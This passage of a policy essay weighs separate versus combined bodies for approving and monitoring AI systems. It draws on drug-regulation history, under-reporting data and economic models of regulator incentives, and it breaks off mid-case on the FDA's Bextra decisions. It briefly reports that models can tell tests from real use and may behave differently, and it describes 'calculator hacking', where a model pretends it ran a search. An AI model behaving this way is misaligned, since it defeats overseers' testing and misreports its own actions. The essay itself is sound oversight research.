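# Separate Institutions for Pre-Deployment and Post-Deployment Oversight of AI

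## What does it mean to split oversight before and after deployment?

Pre-deployment oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining an AI system before its developer makes it available for real use. Post-deployment oversight then means watching the system in use for harm and acting on the findings. Governments already do both for medicines, aircraft, cars and medical devices. For AI the arrangements are new, and it is still an open question whether the body that decides if a system may be deployed (the approver) should also collect and assess the evidence about it in use (the job of a monitor).

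A combined body both approves AI systems and monitors them after deployment. If the two roles are separate, the monitor has no earlier decision of its own to defend, which may help it see failures. But the approver then has to pass knowledge, open questions and duties to the monitor, and the monitor has to send warnings back. Any of these can be lost in this handoff. No AI regime has run long enough to show which effect is larger. Drug regulators have decades of experience with both stages, so medicines are a natural place to start.

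The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, oversees drugs before and after approval. Before approval, FDA staff review clinical trials in which the manufacturer tests the drug on progressively larger groups of people under controlled conditions. After approval, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients may also report reactions. The FDA has more power before approval, because a company that still needs permission to sell has a strong reason to cooperate. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that has studied what an "FDA for AI" might look like, finds that the agency's ability to act drops markedly once a drug is on the market.

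That might suggest putting all the effort into approval. The trouble is arithmetic.

### Why testing before deployment cannot replace monitoring

If n independent trials show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It can be derived by supposing that a harm affects each user independently with probability p, so that the chance of seeing no harm among n test subjects is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for n above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

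*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule, which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. The paper applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the clean record was compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. These figures are worst cases. The true rate may be far lower, but the data cannot show that it is.

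If 3,000 patients try a drug in trials and none has a particular serious reaction, the upper bound on the reaction's rate is 1 in 1,000. The trial results would therefore be consistent with up to 10,000 reactions among 10 million later users.

Medicines are often approved after fewer than 3,000 people have taken them. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. With 1,787 patients the bound rises to about 1 in 600, and with 333 to about 1 in 110. Slow harms are even harder to rule out. Under the international guideline for drugs in long-term use, only 100 patients need a full year of exposure, so a reaction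 that takes a year to appear could affect 3% of users and still not occur in any of those patients.

Safety problems found after approval show that drug regulators made their decisions with part of the evidence missing. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports a study by Joseph Ross and colleagues of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a safety communication. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs that went through a faster approval route between 2011 and 2020 had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of those actions were new warnings,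 and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the figures do not show that most of the approvals were wrong.

Suppose an AI system passes 100,000 test prompts without a failure and then handles a billion uses a day (a round number for illustration). By the same calculation, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the need for so much testing by extrapolating from smaller samples. They measure how close the worst test questions come to producing a bad answer, and project how much closer the worst questions in a larger sample would come. When they extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86%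 of the misuse cases. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a tenfold error is large for someone deciding whether to approve a system.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make the assumption explicit in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They bound the chance that a developer's next test session will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The rule of three takes the number of tests as fixed in advance, but their method lets the developer check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. The basic guarantee holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution that the system will meet in deployment. An extension covers tests drawn from a different distribution if the developer knows how the two differ, but it doesn't cover uses that people invent after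 release.

Ordinary AI tests do not come close to this standard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests or real traffic. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently in real use than it does in tests.

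Williams and colleagues try to predict how often a model will misbehave after release by replaying past conversations. They take the opening of a conversation, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates that followed release, and where rates changed substantially, they predicted the direction much better than OpenAI's older tests did. But the method badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to a mismatch between the replay environment and the real one. Engineers can probably fix that mismatch, but only data from after release revealed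 the error. Williams and colleagues also concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### Five tasks and where to put them

Oversight consists of five tasks, so a regulator can split it in more than one place. The first task is to approve the product, with or without conditions. The second is to detect signals, which are evidence that suggests a new or larger risk but does not yet confirm it. The third is to assess whether a signal is real, how common the harm is and how the product's benefits compare with that harm. The fourth is to decide on action, which may be a warning, a restriction, a withdrawal or nothing. The fifth, which may be needed after a grave accident, is to investigate why it happened.

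A different body can handle each task. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* (Khan, Hamid and Babar, 2023) describes how New Zealand divides the work on medicines already in use among several bodies. (Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of harms from medicines in use.) A centre at the University of Otago collects reports of suspected reactions under contract. Medsafe, a unit of the health ministry, reviews the reports with the centre and takes any regulatory action, while a separate committee advises the minister. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no role in approval or regulation. It sits outside the Department of Transportation, which contains the aviation regulator. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who wanted to move drug safety out of the FDA cited the Board as their model.

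In principle the five tasks allow a great many combinations. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Who monitors | Who can order a warning, restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | The team | The same team | The team |
| Two offices in one agency | One office | Another office | Depends on the agency's internal rules |
| Advisory monitor | The approver | A separate body | The approver |
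| Monitor with powers | The approver | A separate body | The monitor |
| Private assessor, public monitor | A private organisation | A public authority | The public authority |

European product law has the last of these. Notified bodies, which are often private, assess certain products before sale, and public market surveillance authorities check products already on the market.

The table combines how separate the bodies are with which of them has the power to act, and the two are easy to confuse. An advisory monitor can have its own building, budget and staff and still be unable to stop anything. Two offices within the same agency can be just as unequal. At the FDA in the early 2000s, the monitoring office had to persuade the approving office to act. Readers can therefore learn little from seeing separate bodies on an organisation chart unless they also know which of the five tasks moved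 and whether the power to decide moved with them.

### How reports of harm arrive, and why most do not

A monitor can assess only the information it receives, whichever institution houses it. For medicines, that information comes mainly from spontaneous reporting. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist who suspects that a drug has made a patient ill sends a form to a national centre, where staff add it to a database and look for reactions that are reported more often than expected. The law usually requires manufacturers to report. Reporting is often voluntary for health professionals, although Japan has required it of them since 2003. Some regulators also search health records for patterns themselves.

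Spontaneous reporting covers everyone who takes a drug, so it can catch reactions too rare for any trial to detect, but it depends on someone taking the trouble to file a report. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that first counted adverse reactions through intensive data collection and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

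Doctors in general practice report serious reactions more often than reactions overall, but most still go unreported. In five of the general-practice studies, the median share missing was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. For serious reactions, the median was 95% in five hospital studies and 85% in 19 studies of particular drugs paired with particular serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian example in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme.

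In the earlier example, 10,000 of the 10 million users suffer the reaction. If 94% of those cases go unreported, in line with the median, the monitor receives 600 reports, scattered over years and clinics. Those reports may well be enough to raise a signal, but they can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows what share of this drug's cases are reported.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report adverse reactions. The reasons included ignorance of what to report and how (in 86% of the studies), lethargy, meaning no time, no interest or too much paperwork (85%), fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion (45%), and the belief that one can hardly ever be sure the drug was to blame (34%). The belief that only well-tolerated drugs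 get onto the market appeared in 46% of the studies. It matters most for the design of oversight, because it means that approval can itself discourage the reports that would correct it. These percentages are shares of studies, not of clinicians, and many of the underlying surveys were weak. The reviewers found minimal change since their previous review in 2009.

### Where AI differs from a drug

The AI Now Institute calls a drug "a fixed object", and patients take the same pill ten years later that the approver examined. AI systems change. Williams and colleagues drew their data from four successive OpenAI models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. Among drugs that had a safety event, the first typically took 4.2 years to appear, and an AI model would probably be replaced long before then. Behaviour also changes between releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied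 more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the company's updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. An approver of AI therefore has to decide which changes need a fresh approval, and a monitor has to know which version produced a given failure.

Users also change what the system is used for. Doctors do the same with drugs when they prescribe them off-label, which they may lawfully do at another dose, for another disease, or to children when only adults took part in the trials. A monitor can check these prescriptions against the drug's label, but a general-purpose AI system has no complete list of intended uses to check against. This is why the AI Now Institute doubts that drug-style approval suits the underlying models as well as it suits particular applications built on them.

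For a monitor, the largest difference between drugs and AI may be who holds the evidence. People who do not work for the manufacturer see a drug's side effects in surgeries and hospitals, but much of the evidence about an AI system is in its developer's logs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring draws on: how other firms have built the model into their products, how people use those products, and reports of incidents and their effects. Companies hold most of the first two. The replay method worked best on recent private conversations, which Williams and colleagues describe as "available only to AI developers". Outsiders can use public chats instead, but they learn less. When Williams and colleagues repeated the method with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

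In one respect this puts AI ahead of medicine. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to report, and automated filters can scan them at a scale that no network of doctors could match. A monitor with full access to them might avoid much, but not all, of the under-reporting that Hazell and Shakir documented. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also points out that the signs of one failure may be spread across several companies, so that no single actor sees them all. Somebody also still has to report harms that happen after the system produces its output, because the log doesn't record them, and the person harmed may be a job applicant or borrower who doesn't know an AI system was involved. *The California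 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends collecting reports from developers and users, partly to narrow the gap between what industry and government know. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report some serious incidents.

Access to data also has to be arranged early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (how many people used a system, and for what) may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start of deployment. The approver should therefore require these records before deployment, while the developer still needs permission, even though only the monitor will use them. If the approver and the monitor are separate bodies, the monitor has to tell the approver what data it will need before the system is deployed.

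## In theory, should separation help or hinder detection?

Even with complete records, somebody has to interpret the reports and act on them. Economists and political scientists have modelled how public bodies do this, mostly with banks, budgets and medicines in mind.

### Why an approver may be slow to admit a mistake

Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor (1995), in *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, summarise Boot and Thakor's 1993 model of a bank regulator. In the model, a bank operates for two periods, and because its deposits are fully insured, its owners can gamble at the insurer's expense. In the first period the regulator can check how risky the bank's investments are and order a change. Later it sees how much capital the bank has left and decides whether to close it. For society, it is best to close the bank when its capital is so low that the owners would choose a gamble that loses money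 on average. But the regulator also wants a reputation for checking banks well, and a closure suggests that its earlier check failed. It therefore closes banks later than it should, which leads them to take more risk in the first period.

The same reasoning applies to a body that approves a product and later has to decide whether to withdraw it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a faulty product in use does the public 100 units of harm, while keeping a sound one in use brings 25 units of benefit. If p is the chance that the product is faulty, keeping it in use is worth 25(1 − p) − 100p on average, and withdrawing it is worth zero. A neutral body, with no stake in the approval, withdraws the product once this value drops below zero, which happens when p passes 20%. A body that approved the product itself and would lose 15 units in reputation by withdrawing it waits until the value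 drops below −15, which happens when p passes 32%.

To estimate how much longer that wait is, suppose the chance of a fault starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and each report of harm doubles the odds.

| Reports so far | Odds of a fault | Chance of a fault | Value to the public of keeping the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | +19 |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% | +13 |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% | +3 |
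| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% | −12 |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% | −32 |

The neutral body acts after three reports and the approver after four. At three reports, the approver can see that the product does more harm than good, but it waits because its own loss of 15 exceeds the public's expected loss of 12. If only 6% of cases are reported, as in the median study of drug reactions, each further report represents about 17 people harmed.

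Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, made this argument about drugs in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006). He pointed out that the FDA office with legal authority over drugs on the market was the same office that had approved them, so it had the least reputational reason to revisit those approvals. Carpenter called this a conflict of interest as powerful as the more familiar kind, in which outside advisers have taken industry money. John Nestor, a medical reviewer at the agency, had described the problem to Congress in 1963. He said that staff treated past decisions as "sacrosanct" and that colleagues were indifferent or even hostile to medical opinions that reopened them. But such testimony shows only that some staff saw reluctance, and Carpenter concedes that the effect of reputation is "certainly difficult to prove".

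Nestor also complained that staff would not reopen past commitments to the drug industry. Keeping a commitment is sometimes sensible, since a company may not build a factory or train its staff if the regulator can change its mind at any time. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to look again. They study activities whose effects on others become clearer only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. An approver that declines to reopen a case may therefore be protecting the public's interest in stable rules, or its own reputation, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which.

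Morrison and White's *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (2013) makes a case for hiding some failures. In its model, depositors without insurance rely on a regulator to keep unsound banks out of the market. If the regulator closes one bank, depositors learn that the regulator's screening is worse than they had thought, and they may withdraw their money from sound banks that it also screened. A regulator with a middling reputation can therefore serve society best by secretly keeping the weak bank open. Secrecy is unnecessary when the regulator's reputation is very strong, because the other banks survive the bad news, and it isn't worthwhile when the reputation is very weak, because the screening is too poor for the banks to be worth saving. Secrecy also has a drawback, since depositors who expect it are less willing to use banks.

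Something similar could happen if withdrawing one AI system led hospitals to switch off others that worked well. A separate monitor would not remove this danger, because withdrawing a system would still cast doubt on everything else the approver had passed. But the monitor would have less reason to exaggerate the danger to protect itself.

### How far the evidence supports the reputation argument

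Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has tested parts of this argument on real regulators. *Organizational Reputations and the Observability of Public Warnings in 10 Pharmaceutical Markets* (Maor, 2011) examines what determines how much the media report on drug regulators' errors, using data from 1975 to 2004 for ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Israel. Coverage was lowest for regulators known for their scientific expertise in assessing drugs before approval, and for regulators that followed the decisions of such experts. It was highest for regulators known in the media as guarantors of public safety. Maor concludes that the results undermine Carpenter's assumption that a regulator cannot recover the reputation it loses by approving a dangerous drug.

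If that is right, a reputational loss of 15 may be too high for an approver with a strong scientific reputation, and separation would help less. With a loss of 5, the threshold in the example is only 24%, and the approver acts after three reports, just as a neutral body would. But Maor measured press coverage, not how quickly regulators noticed harm or withdrew drugs, so the study cannot show whether a separate monitor would have been faster or slower.

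*The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) measured how long two enforcement divisions in the FDA's drug centre took to decide on warning letters, which formally notify companies that they have broken the rules. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was that they enforced too little. The divisions acted faster when press coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work became more critical, and slowed down when it became more favourable. The effect appeared only when coverage was fairly intense.

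This is good evidence that a regulator's concern for its reputation can change its pace, but here the concern pushed it towards action. The evidence bears less directly on separation, because the FDA can accuse a company of breaking the rules in a warning letter without admitting that it should never have approved the drug. Neither study observed an approver deciding whether to reverse itself or compared a combined body with a separate monitor.

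They do suggest a correction to the worked example, which assumed that the approver loses reputation only by withdrawing the product. Suppose it also loses 15 if it keeps a faulty product in use, because the fault is certain to come out later. The threshold then falls from 32% to about 29%, and three reports are enough again. If people think much worse of a regulator that ignored a fault than of one that admitted it, so that the approver loses 75 when the fault comes out, the threshold returns to 20%. Journalists and independent researchers who reliably expose failures can therefore achieve part of what separation is meant to achieve. This may help less with AI than with medicines, because AI developers hold so much of the evidence.

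### Deadlines, budgets and opposed advocates

Apart from reputation, time pressure might also lead a combined body to monitor badly. Approval work usually has an applicant waiting for an answer, and often a deadline. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts that the United States introduced deadlines for drug approval in 1992, in a law that critics said would make the FDA too dependent on money from drug companies. Nobody is waiting in the same way for an analyst to look again at a drug that went on sale three years ago. A manager who is short of staff may reasonably move that analyst to an application that is due soon, and may do so repeatedly as new deadlines arrive.

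*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) models the choice between giving two tasks to one agency and splitting them between two. A legislature sets the budgets but cannot see how the agencies use them. It observes only whether each task succeeds, which depends partly on luck. An agency with both tasks can move money from one to the other.

Whether the legislature should combine the tasks depends on what the agency wants. If the agency wants to do less of both tasks than the legislature would like, the legislature should combine them. It can then reserve the largest reward for success on both, so that the agency risks losing that reward if it neglects either. But if the agency values one task more than the legislature does, combining them lets the agency divert money to that task, which separate budgets prevent. Ting compares this result with an earlier one by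 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who found that an employer may want to ban tasks that a worker values much more than the employer does, because the worker would put too much effort into them.

An approver under deadline pressure seems closer to the agency with a favourite task, and that case favours separation. A legislature could instead try the cheaper remedy of reserving money for monitoring within a combined body. But Ting notes that agencies with complex work can get around such instructions, as in the 1990s, when California's legislature had only limited success in making the state's transport department follow its spending wishes. Ting deliberately leaves out any savings from having the same people do both tasks, to isolate the effect of incentives, so the model cannot show whether those savings outweigh the diverted money.

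In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give a different argument for dividing the work. They ask when two opposed advocates will uncover more than one neutral inquirer. In their model, a decision-maker must choose one of two opposite changes or keep the status quo, and relies on others to look for evidence. The decision-maker cannot see how hard they looked and can reward them only according to the decision.

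A neutral inquirer who investigates both sides may find good evidence for each. The findings then cancel out and the decision is to leave things as they are, which is also what would have happened if the inquirer had found nothing or never looked. Rewarding the inquirer when nothing changes therefore rewards idleness. Rewarding change has a different fault, because an inquirer who has found evidence for one side has every reason to stop before finding evidence for the other. The problem is easier to solve with two advocates. Each is paid only if the decision goes their way, so each has a reason to search and neither is paid for idleness.

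The manufacturer already argues for its product, and a separate monitor that earns credit for finding harm would argue the other side. A combined body is expected to be fair to both sides, so it may argue the case against the product less vigorously.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model fits this setting imperfectly, however, because its advocates present their evidence to a third party with no stake in either side. An advisory monitor has to present its evidence to the approver, which does have a stake, while a monitor with powers of its own both makes the case and decides it.

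Advocates may also hide evidence that hurts their cause, and they can be too eager to act. Suppose the monitor in the worked example gains 10 in reputation each time it withdraws a product. It will withdraw the product once the chance of a fault passes 12%, which takes only two reports, even though the product is still worth keeping at that point. Separation replaces the approver's bias with whatever bias the monitor's rewards create, so the monitor's designers have to choose those rewards carefully.

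### What two bodies can lose between them

The people who approved a product know things that are not in the file. They may remember which test result was borderline, which worry the developer talked them out of, and which question they left until there was more experience of real use. A monitor that receives reports of harm without this knowledge may treat an expected problem as a surprise, or dismiss as noise a problem that the approver feared. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on drug safety, opposed splitting the FDA partly because the people weighing a drug's risks after approval also need to understand its benefits.

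*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) models this trade-off formally. Politicians often respond to disasters by splitting agencies with competing missions, as they did after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, so that each new agency has a clear aim. In the model, an agency does perform worse when it is unsure which of its goals matters most, but one agency can still outperform two if the tasks behind the goals need coordination. The need for coordination also grows in the same circumstances that make unclear goals most damaging. Conflict between an agency's two missions is therefore not enough reason by itself for a legislature to split the agency.

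A combined body may also have more leverage over companies. A developer that wants approval for its next AI model has a reason to answer questions about its current one, and it may answer less carefully when the questions come from a separate monitor with no power over approvals. This advantage could be larger for AI than for medicines because AI developers replace their products much sooner.

An approver may also relax because it expects somebody else to catch its errors. Up to a point it should. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analyse approval followed by possible withdrawal. A product is either good or bad for society, and evidence about it arrives as a noisy signal that drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. Let q be the current probability that the product is good. The best policy consists of three cut-offs:

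- Before approval, abandon the product if q falls to s*.
- Before approval, approve the product if q rises to S*, and keep testing while q lies between s* and S*.
- After approval, withdraw the product if q falls to z*, which lies between s* and S*.

Testing before approval costs money but harms nobody. Evidence from use after approval has no direct cost, but a bad product does damage while that evidence accumulates. The best policy balances the two, which sometimes means approving a product earlier and learning more from real use. In a pandemic, for example, a vaccine that works benefits society far beyond the company's profit, and Henry and colleagues argue for approving it sooner and learning more afterwards.

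Their regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, so they do not compare it with two separate bodies. In their solution, the best withdrawal cut-off, z*, does not depend on the cut-offs used before approval. A separate monitor could therefore choose it correctly without knowing how strict the approver had been, though it would still need the approver's evidence to work out q. The approver, however, would have to predict the monitor's behaviour, because the right S* depends on what will happen to the product after approval, including how readily the monitor will withdraw it.

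An approver that overestimates how well the monitor will perform can approve products it should reject. With the earlier numbers, the approver should reject any product with more than a 20% chance of being faulty if nobody will monitor it. If a monitor will catch half of all faulty products before they do any harm, the approver can accept a chance of up to 33%. Suppose the approver believes this but the monitor catches only a quarter. The correct limit is then 25%, and each product approved with a chance of fault between 25% and 33% does more harm than good on average. The approver made this mistake because it trusted a figure it had no good way to check. It would be more likely to know the true figure if the monitors worked in the same institution.

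Companies may also become less careful. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can act only after launch, by investigating, fining the firm or banning the product. They find that when the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch, the firm stops investigating harm before launch.

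If the expected harm is not large, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so documenting the harm can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The firm could avoid the ban by documenting the harm, but it would then lose all its profit to the fine.

Figueroa and colleagues model a firm and a regulator, not two public bodies, so their model supports the worry about relaxed approvers only by analogy. It applies more directly to AI developers, who may have little reason to look for problems before deployment when the monitor is strong. An approver who can demand tests before deployment would give them a reason, so on this account the approver's tests matter more when the monitor is strong.

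After a failure, two bodies can also blame each other. *Taking Stock*, Maor's review of research on how regulators protect their reputations in public, includes a study of the Israeli banking regulator from 1996 to 2012. When critics said the regulator was too lenient, it was more inclined to admit a problem, but it mostly shifted the blame to others. In related work, Maor and colleagues found that the same regulator tended to stay silent on matters outside its jurisdiction. Splitting oversight puts more matters outside each body's jurisdiction, so both may stay silent about the same problem. For example, neither might speak up about a developer's unreported change to a model after approval if the approver regards it as a matter of use and the monitor regards it as a new product. One banking regulator is thin evidence for a general rule, although other regulators plausibly have the same incentive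 to avoid blame.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the wider difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top is often unfair, because that person may have known nothing, but spreading the blame across everyone can mean that nobody in particular has to answer. Thompson thought individuals should instead answer for what they did or failed to do.

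AI spreads responsibility further, since one company may build the model, another may build a product on it, and a third may deploy that product. Thompson's answer works only if somebody can reconstruct who knew what and when, so two oversight bodies would need to record each warning and who received it. Many people share responsibility within a combined body too, but the public at least knows which institution to ask.

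### When a second body is a real backup

People sometimes defend separate bodies on the ground that one may catch faults the other misses. In scholarship, this defence goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau, who argued in 1969 that duplication in government need not be waste. As Ting summarises the idea, politicians can insure themselves against random failures in a single agency by building redundancy into the system. If two bodies each catch half of all faults, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they catch three quarters.

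For separation to help detection, both bodies must do the same job and fail independently. A plain split between approval and monitoring does not meet the first condition, because the approver does not watch the product in use and the monitor starts only after the approver has finished. For a fault that appears only in use, the two bodies work in series, which makes them less reliable together than the weaker one is alone. Independence is also hard to achieve. If both bodies rely on the same database of reports, they will both miss the harms that nobody reported.

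Landau's argument also treats each body's performance as fixed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agencies that choose how much effort to make and which policies to pursue. Redundancy can then help politicians whose aims differ from those of the agencies. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the politicians want, and politicians may not need it if they can take the job away from an agency that does it badly. Each agency may also leave the work to the others, and several can then do worse than one. In the example of two bodies that each catch half of all faults when working alone, the pair does better than a single body only if each still catches more than about 29% once it knows about the other.

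### Combining the effects in one calculation

A fault in a product already in use leads to action only if somebody notices it, the warning reaches the people who decide, and those people act. The chance that all three happen is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The second step succeeds only if the people who decide receive the warning along with what the approver knows about the product, so it can fail even when the monitor makes its own decisions. These numbers are invented, but each difference between the rows reflects one of the arguments above.

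| Arrangement | Noticed | Passed on | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined body | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Monitor with powers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Advisory monitor | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Both separate monitors notice more faults than the combined body, because they have no approval of their own to defend and no approval deadlines to meet. But they also lose more warnings in the handoff. The monitor with powers makes up for this by acting on three quarters of the warnings it receives. The advisory monitor has to persuade the approver, which is as reluctant as before, so fewer faults lead to action than under the combined body. To match the combined body, it would have to pass on 79% of its warnings instead of 70%.

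The advantage of the monitor with powers is also fragile, because it disappears if the pass-on rate falls below 0.53 (0.6 × 0.53 × 0.75 is again about 0.24). But a pass-on rate of 0.7 may be too low for a monitor whose analysts and decision-makers share an office. If such a monitor routinely obtained the approver's files and passed on 95% of warnings, the total would rise to 0.43.

Laxer approval could cancel the gain even if monitoring stayed the same. Suppose that 10 of every 100 approved products are faulty. The combined body leaves about 7.6 of them in use, and the monitor with powers leaves about 6.9. If the approver relaxes because it trusts the monitor, and lets through just over 11 faulty products instead of 10, the monitor with powers also leaves 7.6 in use. Approval could easily become that much laxer without anyone noticing, since nobody can count faulty products until they fail.

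The table also leaves out false alarms. If 10 of every 100 products are faulty, the monitor with powers stops about 0.8 more than the combined body does. At the earlier values of 100 for the harm from a faulty product and 25 for the benefit of a sound one, the extra catches are worth about 78. The public is no better off if the monitor also wrongly withdraws just over 3 more of the 90 sound products. A monitor that earns praise for each withdrawal might well withdraw that many.

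Changing the design could matter more than any of these adjustments. Suppose the combined body keeps monitoring and a monitor with powers watches the same products alongside it. If the two miss faults independently and neither becomes less vigilant, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (0.76 × 0.68), or about 0.48. That is twice the combined body's chance alone, though the public would pay for much of the work twice.

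## What happened at the US drug regulator, where separate offices approve and monitor?

The FDA approves medicines in one office and monitors them in another. In the early 2000s the approving office, the Office of New Drugs, decided whether a medicine could go on sale and what to do if it later proved harmful. The monitoring office, the Office of Drug Safety (later renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology), studied the evidence of harm and gave advice, but could not order a warning or a withdrawal. This is probably the best-documented case of an advisory monitor, but it is not evidence of how a monitor with those powers would perform.

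Much of the evidence comes from *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Members of Congress had asked GAO to examine the two offices after controversies in 2004 over antidepressants for children and the painkiller Vioxx. GAO interviewed staff and managers, read internal documents and studied four drugs in detail: Arava for arthritis, Baycol for high cholesterol, Propulsid for heartburn and Bextra for pain. The FDA had eventually acted on all four, so the sample leaves out any danger that the agency never acted on. GAO warns against generalising from these cases, and it did not judge which office was right about the science.

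### An adviser that mostly answered questions

In 2005 the approving office had 715 staff and the monitoring office had 106, of whom only 47 worked in the division with the main responsibility for monitoring drugs on the market. Some gap was reasonable because reviewing applications is a large job, but it also reflected how Congress funded the work. Fees from drug companies covered more than half of the approving office's spending. From 1992 to 2002 the law barred the FDA from using those fees to monitor drugs after approval, so having a separate office did not protect the budget for monitoring.

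The monitoring office delivered its advice in written analyses called consults. Its main surveillance division completed about 600 safety consults in fiscal year 2004. The approving office requested 71% of them and other bodies requested 22%. The division started only 7% on its own initiative, and that share had been falling. Staff also routinely screened incoming reports of harm, so the 7% understates how much monitoring they did on their own initiative. But most of their detailed work answered questions from the approving office.

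The office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. One staff member told GAO that safety problems take a long time to resolve, so a leader needs to know their history.

Monitoring staff also said that the approving office sometimes answered consults late or not at all, and several described their work as falling into a "black hole". The director of the approving office conceded that its staff probably did not explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The approving staff's main complaint was that the consults were too long and too academic. Managers in the monitoring office did not keep track of its warnings, so they could not easily follow up on those that were lost. When GAO asked what safety actions the monitoring office had recommended in 2004, the office could not produce a summary.

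These handoff failures, which people fear from separate institutions, happened inside a single agency. However, staff in both offices told GAO that the offices usually agreed. The FDA objected to GAO's description of the monitoring office as a consultant and called the two offices equal partners. GAO kept the description because only the approving office could decide.

### Three warnings that met resistance

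The FDA approved the painkiller Bextra in November 2001. The following year its manufacturer told the agency about serious skin reactions, some of which can kill. The monitoring office found that doctors were reporting these reactions more often for Bextra than for two similar drugs, Vioxx and Celebrex, and by November 2002 the label carried a warning. In March 2004 the monitoring staff recommended a boxed warning because the reporting rate was 13 times that of Vioxx. Two division directors in the monitoring office agreed, but the approving office did not.

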